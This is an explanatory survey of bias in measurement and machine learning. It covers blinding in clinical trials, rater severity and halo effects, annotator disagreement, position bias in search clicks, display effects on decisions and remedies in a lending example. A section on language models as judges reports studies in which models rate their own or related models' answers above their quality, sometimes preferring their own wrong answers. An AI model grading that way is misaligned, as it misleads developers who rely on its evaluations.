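The usual safeguard in medicine is blinding, which means hiding from assessors which treatment each patient received. Many trials do not use it. Hróbjartsson and colleagues cite a study of orthopaedic trauma trials, 90% of which did not blind the assessment of outcomes.

The most direct way to measure the effect of blinding is to have a blinded and an unblinded assessor judge the same patients. Hróbjartsson and colleagues found 21 trials with usable data of this kind on yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a wound had healed. For each trial, they divided the unblinded assessors' odds ratio by the blinded assessors'. A result below 1 means that the unblinded assessors made the treatment look better. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013) did the same for rating scales. *Observer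 bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (2014) covered the time until an event such as a relapse, using hazard ratios, which compare how quickly the event occurs in two groups.

The MetaBLIND study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), compared different trials instead. It used meta-analyses from the Cochrane library of reviews, each combining trials of the same medical question. Within each meta-analysis, it compared the results of trials with blinded assessors with those of trials with unblinded assessors.

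| What the researchers compared | Trials | Effect of not blinding | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two assessments of the same patients, yes-or-no outcomes | 21 | Odds ratio × 0.64 | 0.43 to 0.96 |
| Two assessments of the same patients, rating scales | 16 | Benefit larger by 0.23 standard deviations | 0.06 to 0.40 |
| Two assessments of the same patients, time to an event, standard control treatments | 7 | Hazard ratio × 0.73 | 0.57 to 0.93 |
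| Two assessments of the same patients, time to an event, an eye infection | 4 | Hazard ratio × 1.33 | 0.98 to 1.82 |
| Different trials, subjective outcomes (MetaBLIND) | 397 | Odds ratio × 1.01 | 0.86 to 1.18 |

The first three rows show substantial bias in favour of the new treatment, and the last shows none on average.

In the 21 trials, unblinded assessors were too optimistic about all patients, but more so about those on the new treatment. They recorded 35% fewer treatment failures than blinded assessors in the treatment groups and 18% fewer in the control groups. Reclassifying only 3% of the patients would have removed the bias in the median trial.

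A high rate of agreement between assessors does not rule out a serious bias. Suppose a trial has 100 patients in each group, and a blinded assessor records 30 failures with the new treatment and 40 without it. The odds ratio for failure is (30/70)/(40/60) = 0.64. An unblinded assessor records the same outcome for 194 of the 200 patients (97%) but counts six of the 30 failures with the new treatment as successes. The odds ratio becomes (24/76)/(40/60) = 0.47, which is 0.74 times the blinded figure.

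The largest gap on a rating scale came from a trial of two injections for facial wrinkles. Three investigators who judged photographs without knowing the treatment found a benefit of 0.47 standard deviations, while the investigators who had given the injections and inspected the patients in person found 1.57. Some of that gap may have arisen because one group judged photographs and the other saw the patients. Every trial in the 2012 review also had such complications, although they did not clearly affect the review's results.

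### How both findings can be true

The results conflict less than they seem to, because a true average ratio of 0.9 would lie inside both the interval for the 21 trials and MetaBLIND's. In *The impact of blinding on trial results*, Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) pooled three reviews of trials with both blinded and unblinded assessors and obtained 0.86, with an interval from 0.81 to 0.92. They also pooled 12 studies that compared different trials and obtained 0.82. The only one of these studies that adjusted for other features of the trials gave 1.04. It covered 46 meta-analyses and 397 trials, the same numbers as MetaBLIND.

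Bias can also run in either direction, so an average may hide it. The four eye-infection trials compared a drug taken by mouth with the same drug given into a vein. Unblinded assessors tended to favour the intravenous control, perhaps because they expected it to work better. If half of all trials had a ratio of 0.8 and half had 1.25, the average on a logarithmic scale would be 1, although every trial was biased. MetaBLIND's estimate of how much the bias varied between medical questions was small but very uncertain, so it neither supports nor rules out the explanation that opposite biases cancelled out.

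Trials that blind their assessors differ from other trials in other ways too. In MetaBLIND, their odds of having properly concealed the allocation of patients to groups were three times as high. Poor concealment usually exaggerates a treatment's benefit, so it should have inflated the results of unblinded trials. But unblinded trials may more often resemble everyday practice, with a wider range of patients who take their medicine less regularly. That would shrink the measured benefit and could offset the assessors' optimism. *Patient, Physician, and Assessor Blinding in Phase III Randomized Trials in Oncology* shows how such comparisons can mislead. Among 237 cancer trials, those with blinded central reviewers had 1.84 times the odds of meeting their main goal. Blinding is unlikely to make a drug work better, so those trials probably differed in other respects.

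Moustgaard and colleagues also had to infer from published reports whether many of the trials had blinded their assessors. If the true ratio were 0.80 but 20% of the trials in each category belonged in the other, the measured difference on a logarithmic scale would be only 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6 of the real one. The measured ratio would then be 0.87.

The type of outcome does not explain the conflict very well. MetaBLIND's ratios were 0.94, 1.05 and 1.10 for outcomes with low, moderate and high subjectivity, a slight trend against the expectation that bias increases when assessors have to use more judgement. The 2012 review found the expected trend, but it was not statistically significant.

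Comparisons within trials are better evidence that knowing the treatment changes what assessors record, because both assessors judge the same patients, but they don't show how often this matters as well. Few trials use both blinded and unblinded assessors, and 15 of the 21 studied concerned surgery or another procedure. For drug side effects, *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* found no average difference across 858 trials (a ratio of 1.00, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.07). Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using their average to correct any single trial, since nobody can predict the size or direction of its bias. Moustgaard and colleagues still recommend blinding wherever it is feasible.

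Observers' optimism distorts results most in studies without a control group, because optimism that affects both groups cancels out when they are compared. This may be why findings on observer bias in cancer trials vary with trial design. *Local Investigators Significantly Overestimate Overall Response Rates* found that in trials without control groups, the doctors running the trial reported more tumour responses than blinded reviewers did. In controlled melanoma trials, *Survival Assessment by Central Review vs. Local Investigator in Metastatic Melanoma* found that doctors and reviewers agreed closely, and their differences rarely changed a trial's statistical conclusion.

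### Severity and halo effects

Examiners who mark essays and managers who rate employees are also observers. They can err systematically without having expectations about any particular person, for instance by marking everyone harshly. This counts as observer bias only under a wider definition, which covers any systematic difference the observer introduces between true and recorded values.

Many-facet Rasch measurement, which the psychometrician John Linacre developed in the 1980s, estimates each rater's severity. It adds a term for severity to the formula that Dhar and colleagues used for benchmark questions:

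P(pass) = 1/(1 + e^−(ability − difficulty − severity))

Suppose a candidate has an ability of 1 and the task has a difficulty of 0. A lenient examiner with a severity of −0.5 will pass the candidate 82% of the time, and a severe examiner with a severity of +0.5 will do so 62% of the time. The model subtracts difficulty and severity from ability to get the log-odds of a pass. For marks on a scale, it does the same for the log-odds of each mark compared with the mark below it, and also subtracts a term for how hard that step is. Once the analyst has estimated the severities, candidates no longer gain or lose by which examiner they had.

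Estimating examiners' severity requires some overlap in what they mark. If one examiner marks all the morning's candidates and another all the afternoon's, a low pass rate in the morning could mean a severe examiner or weak candidates. If both mark some of the same scripts, an analyst can tell these explanations apart. The basic model also assumes that an examiner is equally severe towards everyone. An analyst can add a term for severity towards a particular group, much as test developers check for biased questions. But if all the examiners share a prejudice, their marks will agree and the model will not detect it. Hiding the candidates' names could still help.

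A halo effect occurs when a rater's general impression of someone affects their ratings of that person's separate qualities. Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character were too closely correlated to be independent judgements. The effect makes detailed rating forms less informative than they look. Suppose each rating contains one error from the general impression and a separate error specific to the quality, both with a standard deviation of one point. The average of one officer's ratings of five qualities has a typical error of √(1 + 1/5) = 1.1 points, because all five ratings share the error from the general impression. The typical error falls to √(2/5) = 0.63 points if five officers independently rate one quality each.

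Raters can also influence one another. Under "social bias", Mehrabi and colleagues describe a reviewer who intends to give a low score but decides it would be too harsh after seeing other people's high ones. Five officers who had discussed the soldier beforehand might therefore do little better than one.

### When annotators disagree

The identities and beliefs of annotators, the people who label training data, can affect the labels. In a 2022 study of toxic language ratings by Maarten Sap and colleagues, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. A model trained on their labels would learn to remove harmless posts by Black users and leave up insults against them.

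Annotators sometimes need information that blinding would hide. In a 2019 experiment, Sap and colleagues told some annotators that a tweet was probably in African American English, and those annotators were less likely to call it offensive. A writer's dialect affects what the words mean, so knowing it can help annotators judge them. In a drug trial, blinding works because an assessor can judge whether a wound has closed without knowing the treatment.

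Some disagreement between annotators is error. If two radiologists disagree about whether a bone is broken, one of them is wrong, and a later scan may show which. If an annotator gives the same post a different label a week later, the difference is probably due to carelessness or chance, and averaging several labels will reduce it. Disagreement is harder to classify when it persists after a second look and annotators from different groups tend to give different labels.

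Suppose 100 annotators judge a joke about a minority. Eight of the ten annotators from that minority find it offensive, as do 18 of the other 90. Only 26 of the 100 object, so a majority vote labels the joke inoffensive. That label is correct if it is meant to measure what most readers think, but wrong if it is meant to measure whether the joke offends the people it is about. Adding annotators in the same proportions would not change the result. The developer has to decide what the label is meant to measure, and then whose judgement counts as evidence of it.

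A stable disagreement between annotators can reflect bias rather than a legitimate difference of view, since annotators with racist beliefs may also give the same answers every time. Their labels accurately record their opinions but are biased relative to the norm that equally hostile posts should get equal ratings, whoever the target is.

One practical response is to keep each annotator's labels instead of merging them. In 2022, Mitchell Gordon and colleagues built a system that predicts how individual annotators would label a comment and lets the developer choose a "jury" with a stated mix of people. When practitioners chose their own juries, 14% of the classifications changed. The developer still has to decide who should be on the jury, but that choice is visible, whereas the result of a majority vote depends on who happened to sign up for the work.

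### Language models as raters

Developers increasingly use language models to grade other models' answers, to compare products and to produce training signals. A model that gives its own answers higher grades than they deserve shows self-preference. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported in 2024 that models could often identify their own summaries of news articles, and that training a model to recognise its own text better also made it favour that text more.

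A model may rate its own answers highly because they are good. Suppose a model prefers its own answer to a rival's in 70% of comparisons, and independent experts prefer that model's answer in 60%. If the experts are unbiased, only the ten-point difference is evidence of self-preference. Evangelia Spiliopoulou and colleagues made this kind of comparison in 2025, using human ratings to measure quality. They found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both since superseded, scored their own answers higher than the quality justified and also favoured answers from their own developers' other models.

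Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues (2025) used mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks, where they could check answers without human ratings. Much of the models' preference for their own answers was justified, since stronger models were right more often. But when a model's own answer was wrong, the model often still preferred it to a correct one, and stronger models were more prone to this. Models did this less when they reasoned at length before judging.

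A model judging answers can recognise its own style even when the authors' names are removed. Assessors in blinded drug trials face a similar difficulty, because a patient's side effects can reveal the treatment. In 2025, Taslim Mahbub and Shi Feng tried to disguise the style. Replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, but self-preference returned when they removed most of the stylistic differences between the answers. The model may then be favouring the content, such as an argument it would have made itself.

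Koki Wataoka and colleagues suggested a related explanation in 2024. They found that models gave higher scores to text that was more predictable to them, whether or not they had written it. A model's own text is usually predictable to it, so self-preference could arise without the model recognising its own work. If so, hiding who wrote the text would not remove the bias, because the bias would come from the text itself rather than from a belief about its source.

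A developer can instead use a judge from another company, and show it each pair of answers in both orders because position affects judges too. A newer model from the same company is a poor substitute, because Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that judges favour answers from related models. Even unrelated judges may share a preference for certain kinds of answer. Comparing the judges with one another will not reveal this, but testing them on tasks with checkable answers will.

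## Presentation bias: what people are shown and in what order

Presentation bias occurs when people's responses are distorted by what they see, where they see it and in what order. It differs from observer bias, which comes from a rater's expectations. In its narrowest sense, the term means that people can click only on what a system shows them. If a film service has 10,000 films and puts 100 of them on its home page, the other 9,900 get no clicks there, however good they are. An analyst who treats every missing click as dislike is in effect assuming that the user saw everything, as *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) points out.

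Position bias, also called ranking bias, means that an item near the top of a page gets more clicks than the same item would get lower down. Popularity bias arises when a system gives more exposure to items that are already popular. Suppose two songs are equally good, but by chance one gets 55 plays in its first week and the other 50. A chart with popularity bias then puts the leader first and the other song fifth. Because of position bias, 80% of visitors notice the leader and 20% notice the other song. If 30% of the people who notice either song play it, the next 1,000 visits bring 240 plays for the leader and 60 for the other.

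The NIST glossary defines presentation bias more widely, to include the effects of ranking and of a user interface as well as users' "own self-selected, biased interaction", which it lists again under user interaction bias. The effects of presentation and users' own preferences have different causes, and an experimenter can separate them by showing items in random order. People who favour the top of the page will choose whichever films are there, while people who favour films in Spanish will choose those wherever they appear.

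### Where searchers look and what they click

*Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) tracked students' eye movements while they used Google to answer ten questions. The 29 students with usable recordings looked at the first two results about equally often, but clicked on the first far more. They looked much less at results from about seventh place down, which usually required scrolling.

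The first result may simply have been better. To test this, the researchers secretly varied the order of results for a second group of students, 16 of whom had usable recordings. Some saw Google's normal order, some the top two results swapped, and some the whole page reversed. Other people judged how relevant each result looked. The table covers results pages where a student clicked exactly one of the top two results.

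| Order | Judges' view | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | First more relevant | 19 | 1 |
| Normal | Second more relevant | 5 | 2 |
| Normal | Equal | 9 | 1 |
| Swapped | First more relevant | 15 | 1 |
| Swapped | Second more relevant | 10 | 7 |
| Swapped | Equal | 11 | 3 |

In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007) compared students' choices between two search results with judges' ratings of relevance. Students chose the first result in 20 of 24 cases when the judges rated the two equal, and still chose it in 15 of 24 when the second was more relevant. The researchers suggest that students trusted Google to put the best result first.

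Relevance still affected which results students clicked. Reversing the page of ten results moved the average rank of a clicked result from 2.66 to 4.03 and reduced clicks per query from 0.80 to 0.64. If students had kept choosing the same results, the average rank would have moved to 11 − 2.66, or 8.34. They partly made up for the bad ranking by looking further down, but they also settled for worse results. The sample was small and the pages had no advertisements, so the exact figures may not hold for a modern results page.

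### The examination model

Search companies want to learn from clicks because they are free and plentiful. To do so, they need a model of how position affects them. The simplest, called the examination model, assumes that people click on a result if they see it and find it relevant:

P(click) = P(seen at this rank) × P(relevant)

Suppose a page appears 1,000 times with item A in first place and item B in fifth.

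| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 1 | 5 |
| Chance of being seen | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Chance of being relevant | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Clicks | 240 | 120 |
| Clicks divided by the chance of being seen | 300 | 600 |

Suppose item A, ranked above item B, gets twice as many clicks although B is twice as likely to be relevant. Dividing each item's clicks by its chance of being seen estimates how many clicks it would get if everyone saw it. This method, called inverse propensity weighting, works like weighting survey respondents who had different chances of entering a sample. Without this correction, a system that learns from clicks will keep A at the top, where it collects more clicks. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) warns that models trained on uncorrected clicks can amplify the original bias in this way.

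The correction works only if the estimated chances of being seen are right. If the analyst believes that 40% of users see the fifth result, B's corrected count is 120/0.4 = 300, and the two items appear equally good. Every item must also have some chance of being seen, because an item that nobody sees gets no clicks to correct. Very small chances make the corrected count unreliable. If only 1% of users saw B, it would get about six clicks, give or take 2.4, and the corrected count would be 600, give or take about 240. Analysts often limit this variation by raising every chance below some minimum, such as 0.1, to that minimum. B's corrected count would then vary less, but it would average only 60 instead of 600.

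Few companies can track their users' eyes, so they estimate how likely users are to see each position from items that have appeared in several. If item A gets 240 clicks in first place and 60 when shown equally often in fifth, users are a quarter as likely to see fifth place as first. An item B that gets 120 clicks in fifth place, over the same number of showings, would therefore get 480 in first, twice as many as A. But if A always appears first and B always fifth, the data fit other explanations equally well. B could be no more relevant than A, with half as many users seeing fifth place as first.

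The model also leaves out users' trust in the ranking. The students saw the first two results about equally often but still clicked the first more often, so dividing by the chance of being seen would not have corrected their clicks. Joachims and colleagues proposed a method that does not use these chances. If someone clicks on the first, third and fifth results, the analyst infers that they prefer the third to the second, and the fifth to both the second and the fourth. People mostly read from the top, so they had probably passed over the higher results they did not click. In the first group's data, these inferences matched a judge's preference 80.8% of the time, while two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. However, every inference favours a lower result over a higher one, so the method can find faults in a ranking but cannot confirm that any part of it is right.

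### Corrections on real traffic

Inverse weighting works well when researchers simulate clicks that follow the examination model. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) tested it and several related corrections on records from Baidu, a Chinese search engine. Position clearly affected clicks there, and the corrections made clicks easier to predict, but they did not consistently improve rankings as judged by experts. In one test, the researchers trained language models to rank pages and scored them on how well they put relevant pages near the top. The score was 7.25 without a correction, 6.30 with inverse weighting and 7.46 with another correction. Changing the training objective, without any correction, raised it to 8.48.

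These results do not prove that the corrections failed, because experts and users may want different things. A standard word-matching formula, which used no click data, agreed with the experts better than any of the models trained on clicks did. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) offers another explanation for the poor results on Baidu's data. A good search engine already puts relevant pages at the top, so it is hard to tell how many of their clicks come from relevance and how many from position.

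*Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) examines this problem in the two-tower model, a design popular in industry. One part of the model scores the item and another scores its position. During training, the model adds the two scores to predict clicks. The company then discards the position part and ranks by the item scores alone. The paper proves that the two scores can be separated from the data only if the same items, or items with similar features, have appeared at different ranks. When this holds and the model describes users correctly, it does not matter how good the old ranking was.

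When a new model lacks information that affects clicks, a good existing ranking can make its errors worse. Suppose a shop puts products with fast delivery at the top and customers prefer them, but the new model has no delivery data. It may attribute the extra clicks to position and overcorrect for them. In a simulation of this problem, the old system ranked pages by 136 features and the new model could use only 100 of them. The new model's estimates of the position effect got worse as the old system shuffled its results less. Giving more weight to examples where an item appeared at a rank it rarely held reduced the added error, but it could not help when the ranking never changed.

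Many real systems always show the same ranking for the same request. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) notes that the usual weights, based on the chance that the old system would show an item in a given place, are then unavoidably biased. It proposes weights based on the chance of a click instead, since users may look at any item on a fixed page. These weights remove the bias only under further conditions. Estimating such chances from an item's popularity, as some recommendation systems do, is also risky. According to *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025), a common formula for this penalises popular items too heavily and can produce "probabilities" above 1.

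LinkedIn has had more success with a correction in live use. *Isotonic Layer* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a component that learns, for each position on the page, a curve linking an item's relevance to its chance of a response. The curve can only rise, so a more relevant item never gets a lower prediction in the same position. LinkedIn uses the position curves in training and removes them when it ranks items for users. In live tests, predictions and the consistency of rankings improved significantly, but the component also corrects scores for other purposes, so these gains do not measure the position correction alone. Cheng and colleagues present the method's lack of need for randomised rankings as an advantage, but it probably still depends on similar items having appeared in different positions, for the reason Hager and colleagues gave for two-tower models.

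A service can create the missing variation by shuffling the results on a small share of its pages, much as a lender can approve a few applicants at random. Some users will see worse results. Shuffling also gives new items a chance to be seen, which reweighting old clicks cannot do.

### Order effects between two answers

Position also matters when a person or a language model has only two answers to compare. Developers can test a language model that acts as a judge by showing it the same pair in both orders. If the model picks the first answer both times, or the second both times, its two judgments contradict each other.

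Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models judge summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. The summaries of each article were about equally long, because the judges had tended to prefer longer ones. When the judges had to pick a winner, they gave contradictory verdicts on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. Choosing at random would produce contradictory verdicts on 50% of pairs.

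Most of the judges favoured one position over the other. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders 52 times as often as it chose the second in both. When the article came after the summaries, it favoured the second by 3.6 to 1. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the favoured summary was the one next to the article. A developer therefore cannot measure a judge's bias once and assume it will stay the same in a new prompt.

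Other recent measurements vary widely:

| Study | Judges and task | Result of swapping the order |
|---|---|---|
| *LLMAdBench* (2026) | Eight models comparing answers that contain advertising | Inconsistent in 31.4% of judgements on average, and 24.4% for the best judge |
| *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) | GPT-4o-mini comparing long texts | Inconsistent on 78.7% of pairs in one dataset |
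| *BayesJudge* (2026) | Claude Haiku 4.5 comparing summaries | Chose the second both times for 794 pairs, and the first both times for one |
| *BayesJudge* | DeepSeek-V4-Flash comparing summaries | Chose the second both times for 68 pairs, and the first both times for 38 |

Most of these judges are small or older models, so the figures may overstate the problem for the strongest current ones. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that order has the most effect when the answers are close in quality. This fits Zarei and colleagues' preferred explanation, that judges rely on position when they find little else to distinguish two summaries.

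Repeating a question with the options in the same order does not reveal order bias. In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a study of edited videos, Gemini-3-pro gave the same verdict in 83% to 87% of repeated trials when the order stayed the same, but swapping the videos changed the results greatly. Grading one answer at a time does not fully avoid order bias either, because *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order in which a prompt lists the possible scores also affects the grade.

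The usual remedy is to show every pair in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins twice. An analyst with many judgements can also estimate the size of the order effect, as *DIAL* (2026) does by adding a term for order to a standard model of paired comparisons. In the simplest version,

log-odds of choosing A = preference for A + b if A comes first, or − b if A comes second

Suppose a judge chooses A 90% of the time when A comes first and 60% of the time when it comes second. The log-odds are 2.20 and 0.41. Their average, 1.30, is the preference without the order effect, and corresponds to choosing A 79% of the time. Half their difference, 0.90, is the order effect b. The same calculation works for human raters, although showing each order to a different half of the raters is better, since people remember what they have just read.

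Swapping the order of the answers isolates the effect of order because the answers stay the same. A judge's preference for a feature of the answers, such as formatting, is harder to isolate. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) proves that ordinary comparisons cannot separate such a preference from real differences in quality. The analyst needs two versions of the same content that differ only in that feature.

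Zarei and colleagues also let the judges declare a tie and asked them to reflect on each criterion separately. Together, these changes reduced inconsistent verdicts by 44% to 65%. However, a judge can be consistent without being accurate, for example by calling every pair equal or always choosing the longer summary.

### Scores shown to a decision-maker

How a model's output is presented can also change the decision a person makes with it. This effect enters the pipeline at h, the decision step, and counts as deployment bias if the developers tested the model without the people who use it.

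The format of a number can affect a decision. In an experiment that Paul Slovic and colleagues published in 2000, forensic psychologists and psychiatrists decided whether to discharge a patient from a mental hospital. Some read the risk of violence as a percentage, and others read the same risk as a number of similar patients out of every hundred. Of those who read the percentage, 21% refused to discharge the patient, compared with 41% of those who read the count. The count may have made it easier to picture someone committing a violent act.

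When people see advice can also affect whether they follow it. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with help from an AI tool. Some saw the tool's findings at the start, and others had to record a provisional opinion first. Those who recorded an opinion first were less likely to agree with the tool, whether or not it was right.

A display that makes doctors agree with a tool less often can make them less accurate. Suppose a tool is right about 85 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and doctors accept its answer 90% of the time whether it is right or wrong. They will be correct on 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 15 = 78 questions. If a new display cuts acceptance to 80% in both cases, they will be correct on 71. A better display would make doctors reject more of the wrong answers without rejecting more of the right ones.

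Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's advice more weight than it deserves. Linda Skitka and colleagues (1999) studied it in a simulated flight task, in which some participants monitored the instruments with help from a very reliable but imperfect computer. Those participants missed events that the computer did not report, and they followed its advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. People without the computer did better on the monitoring task. The NIST glossary has a related entry, automation complacency, which also covers the loss of skill that can result from relying on a machine.

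A display effect can also occur when advice comes from a person, since a colleague could give a risk estimate as a percentage or as a count. Automation bias can occur with any format. An experimenter would measure a display effect by changing only the format or timing of the advice, and automation bias by changing only its stated source, telling some participants that it came from a computer and others that it came from a person.

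The display can still strengthen or weaken automation bias. In an experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) compared ways of presenting an AI system's advice. Some designs made people think before relying on it, for instance by asking for their own decision first or by making them wait. People using these designs accepted wrong advice less often than people who simply saw the advice with an explanation. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so a company that chose its display by user satisfaction would tend to reject the most effective designs.

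## Several biases in one system, and which remedy fits which

A single system can have several biases at once. Suppose a lender trains a model on its past loans to predict who will repay, and a loan officer sees the model's score on a screen before making the final decision. All seven biases can enter this system at different points.

| Bias | Point of entry | How it could arise at the lender |
|---|---|---|
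| Historical | X and Y, people's real circumstances | Past job discrimination left one group with smaller savings, so its members really do default more often |
| Selection | s, sampling | The records show repayment only for applicants whom the lender approved |
| Representation | The choice of target population, or s | Only 30 of 10,000 past borrowers were self-employed |
| Behavioural | r, measurement of features | People who apply through a phone app round their income up more than people who apply at a branch |
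| Measurement | r, or t, measurement of the outcome | One branch records a payment that is a week late as a default |
| Observer | r or t | An officer who distrusts a neighbourhood rates its residents as less reliable |
| Presentation | h, the decision | The screen shows some scores in red, and officers refuse those applicants without reading the file |

Two biases can also cancel out. In the earlier example of a lender that approved 500 of 1,000 applicants, 90% of the approved applicants repaid, but only 75% of all applicants would have done so. If clerks had also recorded one in six repayers as defaulters, the records would show a repayment rate of 75%, which matches the rate for all applicants. Correcting only the clerks' errors would move the recorded rate back to 90%. The lender should still correct them, because the model would otherwise learn to reject people who resemble the wrongly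 recorded borrowers, but it would then also have to account for the rejected applicants, whose repayment it never observed.

### Three explanations for the same records

Suppose the lender has records of 500 loans to members of one group, with 300 recorded as repaid and 200 as defaulted. At least three histories could have produced these records.

| History | Really repaid | Really defaulted | True repayment rate | How the records came about |
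|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 300 | 200 | 60% | The records are correct, and the sample reflects the group |
| Missing repayers | 800 | 200 | 80% | The lender kept every file on a default but only three in eight files on repaid loans |
| Misrecorded repayers | 400 | 100 | 80% | Clerks recorded 100 repayers as defaulters |

These histories all produce the same two totals, so the lender needs outside evidence to tell them apart. If repayers were missing, the lender's accounts would show 1,000 loans instead of 500. If clerks had made mistakes, bank statements would show that half of the 200 recorded defaulters had repaid. This second check takes little work, because a random sample of 20 of those files would almost certainly include an error. If neither check finds a fault, the true repayment rate is probably about 60%. If other groups have a higher rate, the difference could be historical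 bias, depending on how it arose. To find out, the lender would need evidence about, for example, the group's wages or the interest rates it had to pay.

Borrowers' recorded features can sometimes help too. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, worked out how selection and wrong labels change data if each depends only on a person's group and true outcome. Applied to the lender, their results give

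- missing repayers: recorded odds of repayment = 3/8 × true odds
- misrecorded repayers: recorded rate of repayment = 3/4 × true rate

Among very safe borrowers, 99% of whom repay, the recorded rate would be 97% if some repayers were missing from the data, but only 74% if clerks had misrecorded a quarter of repayers as defaulters. So if any type of borrower has a recorded rate of 95%, the lender can rule out errors that affect all repayers equally, but not errors that mainly affect some of them, such as people with irregular incomes. The lender also cannot use this check to tell whether repayers are missing or the sample is random, because it doesn't know the true odds of repayment.

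A wrong guess about the bias can add an error or leave one uncorrected. Suppose the lender assumes that repayers are missing from the records and counts each recorded repayer as 8/3 people. If the records were in fact a random sample, it will expect 80% of the group to repay when only 60% will. If clerks misrecorded repayers, the weights will give the correct average of 80%, but the model will still treat 100 good borrowers as defaulters.

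The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows the same ambiguity in a real system. The tax administration used a model to choose parents for audits, and thousands of parents faced false accusations of fraud. The model's training data relied heavily on tips from citizens. Favier and colleagues suggest that this could be selection bias, since people may have been more likely to report fraud by foreigners than the same fraud by Dutch citizens. But if the data treated false tips as evidence of fraud, it also had measurement bias. Auditing a random sample of parents would address the uneven reporting, while correcting for false tips would require someone to check each case before it became a label.

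### Matching the remedy to the source

A remedy can fail when it does not match the source of the bias. In Suresh and Guttag's example of two hospital colleagues, more data on women improved the heart-attack model but not the hiring model, whose labels were ratings by people who marked women down. Suppose those raters gave women 10 points too few on average, and individual ratings had a standard deviation of 15 points. Data on 25 women would put the average shortfall at 10 points, give or take 3. Data on 2,500 women would narrow that margin to 0.3 points but would not reduce the shortfall caused by the raters' prejudice.

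Collecting more data changes s, so it helps only if r and t are sound. A remedy for measurement bias has to change r or t. Suresh and Guttag cite a study by Patton and colleagues of Twitter posts by young people involved with gangs in Chicago. The researchers hired people from the community to interpret the posts, and these annotators recognised that some apparently aggressive phrases were lyrics by a local rapper. Collecting more posts labelled by outsiders would have repeated the mistake of reading the lyrics as aggression.

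Faults in the later steps need other remedies. For aggregation bias, where one model doesn't suit every group, a developer can let the model treat the groups differently. Making predictions independent of group membership, a common attempt at fairness, probably would not help. Developers rarely control step h, where deployment bias arises, but they can make the model easier to interpret and show its users how uncertain each prediction is. Suresh and Guttag give no checklist of remedies, to avoid implying that a complete or general set exists.

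Misclassifying a bias can lead to the wrong remedy. In a Spanish study of hearing loss, most participants had cochlear implants from the same manufacturer. Arias-Duart and colleagues list this under measurement bias, and recommend considering the equipment used to collect data and where the model will be used. But even perfect measurements of these participants would not show how well other companies' implants work. The study would need to recruit people who use those implants, which is a remedy for representation bias.

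### Experiments with a known bias

Experimenters can create a bias of a known type and see which correction undoes it. Baumann and four colleagues at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo wrote a program for this purpose, which they describe in *Bias on Demand* (2023). It generates artificial people, some of whom belong to a disadvantaged group. In simplified form, the part that determines who repays a loan is

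true score = effect of income and other features − b × A + chance

recorded score = true score − m × A + chance

where A is 1 for members of the disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else. A person counts as a repayer if the score is above a threshold. The experimenter sets the historical bias with b and the measurement bias with m.

The two biases add up in the records, so setting b to 2 and m to 0 produces almost the same records as setting b to 0 and m to 2. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), which adapts the program, therefore combines the two label biases in a single setting. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) uses similar equations to simulate loans, with salary and city zone as features, and keeps the two biases separate. An experimenter can do this because they set the true scores, whereas a lender sees only the records.

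Baumann and colleagues trained a model on each artificial dataset and tried several corrections, including removing group membership from the data and setting a separate cut-off for each group. Some cut-offs equalised approval rates across whole groups, and others equalised them only among the people whom the records showed as suitable. They tested biased features in a college admissions example and biased labels in a loan example.

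| Bias created | Removing group membership | Equal approval rates | Equal approval of recorded suitable people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical, in a feature | No effect | Achieved, but accuracy falls as the bias grows | Achieved with little loss of accuracy |
| Measurement, in a feature | Creates unfairness and lowers accuracy | Little to correct | Little to correct |
| Historical, in the label | Equalises approval rates | Achieved, but accuracy falls as the bias grows | Achieved with little loss of accuracy |
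| Measurement, in the label | Corrects the bias | Corrects the bias | Fails |

Removing group membership from the data can therefore fully correct a bias or do harm. It does harm when a feature understates one group's abilities, because a model that cannot tell who belongs to the group cannot learn to adjust for the error. However, a lender may be unable to make this adjustment because it conflicts with the norm against disparate treatment.

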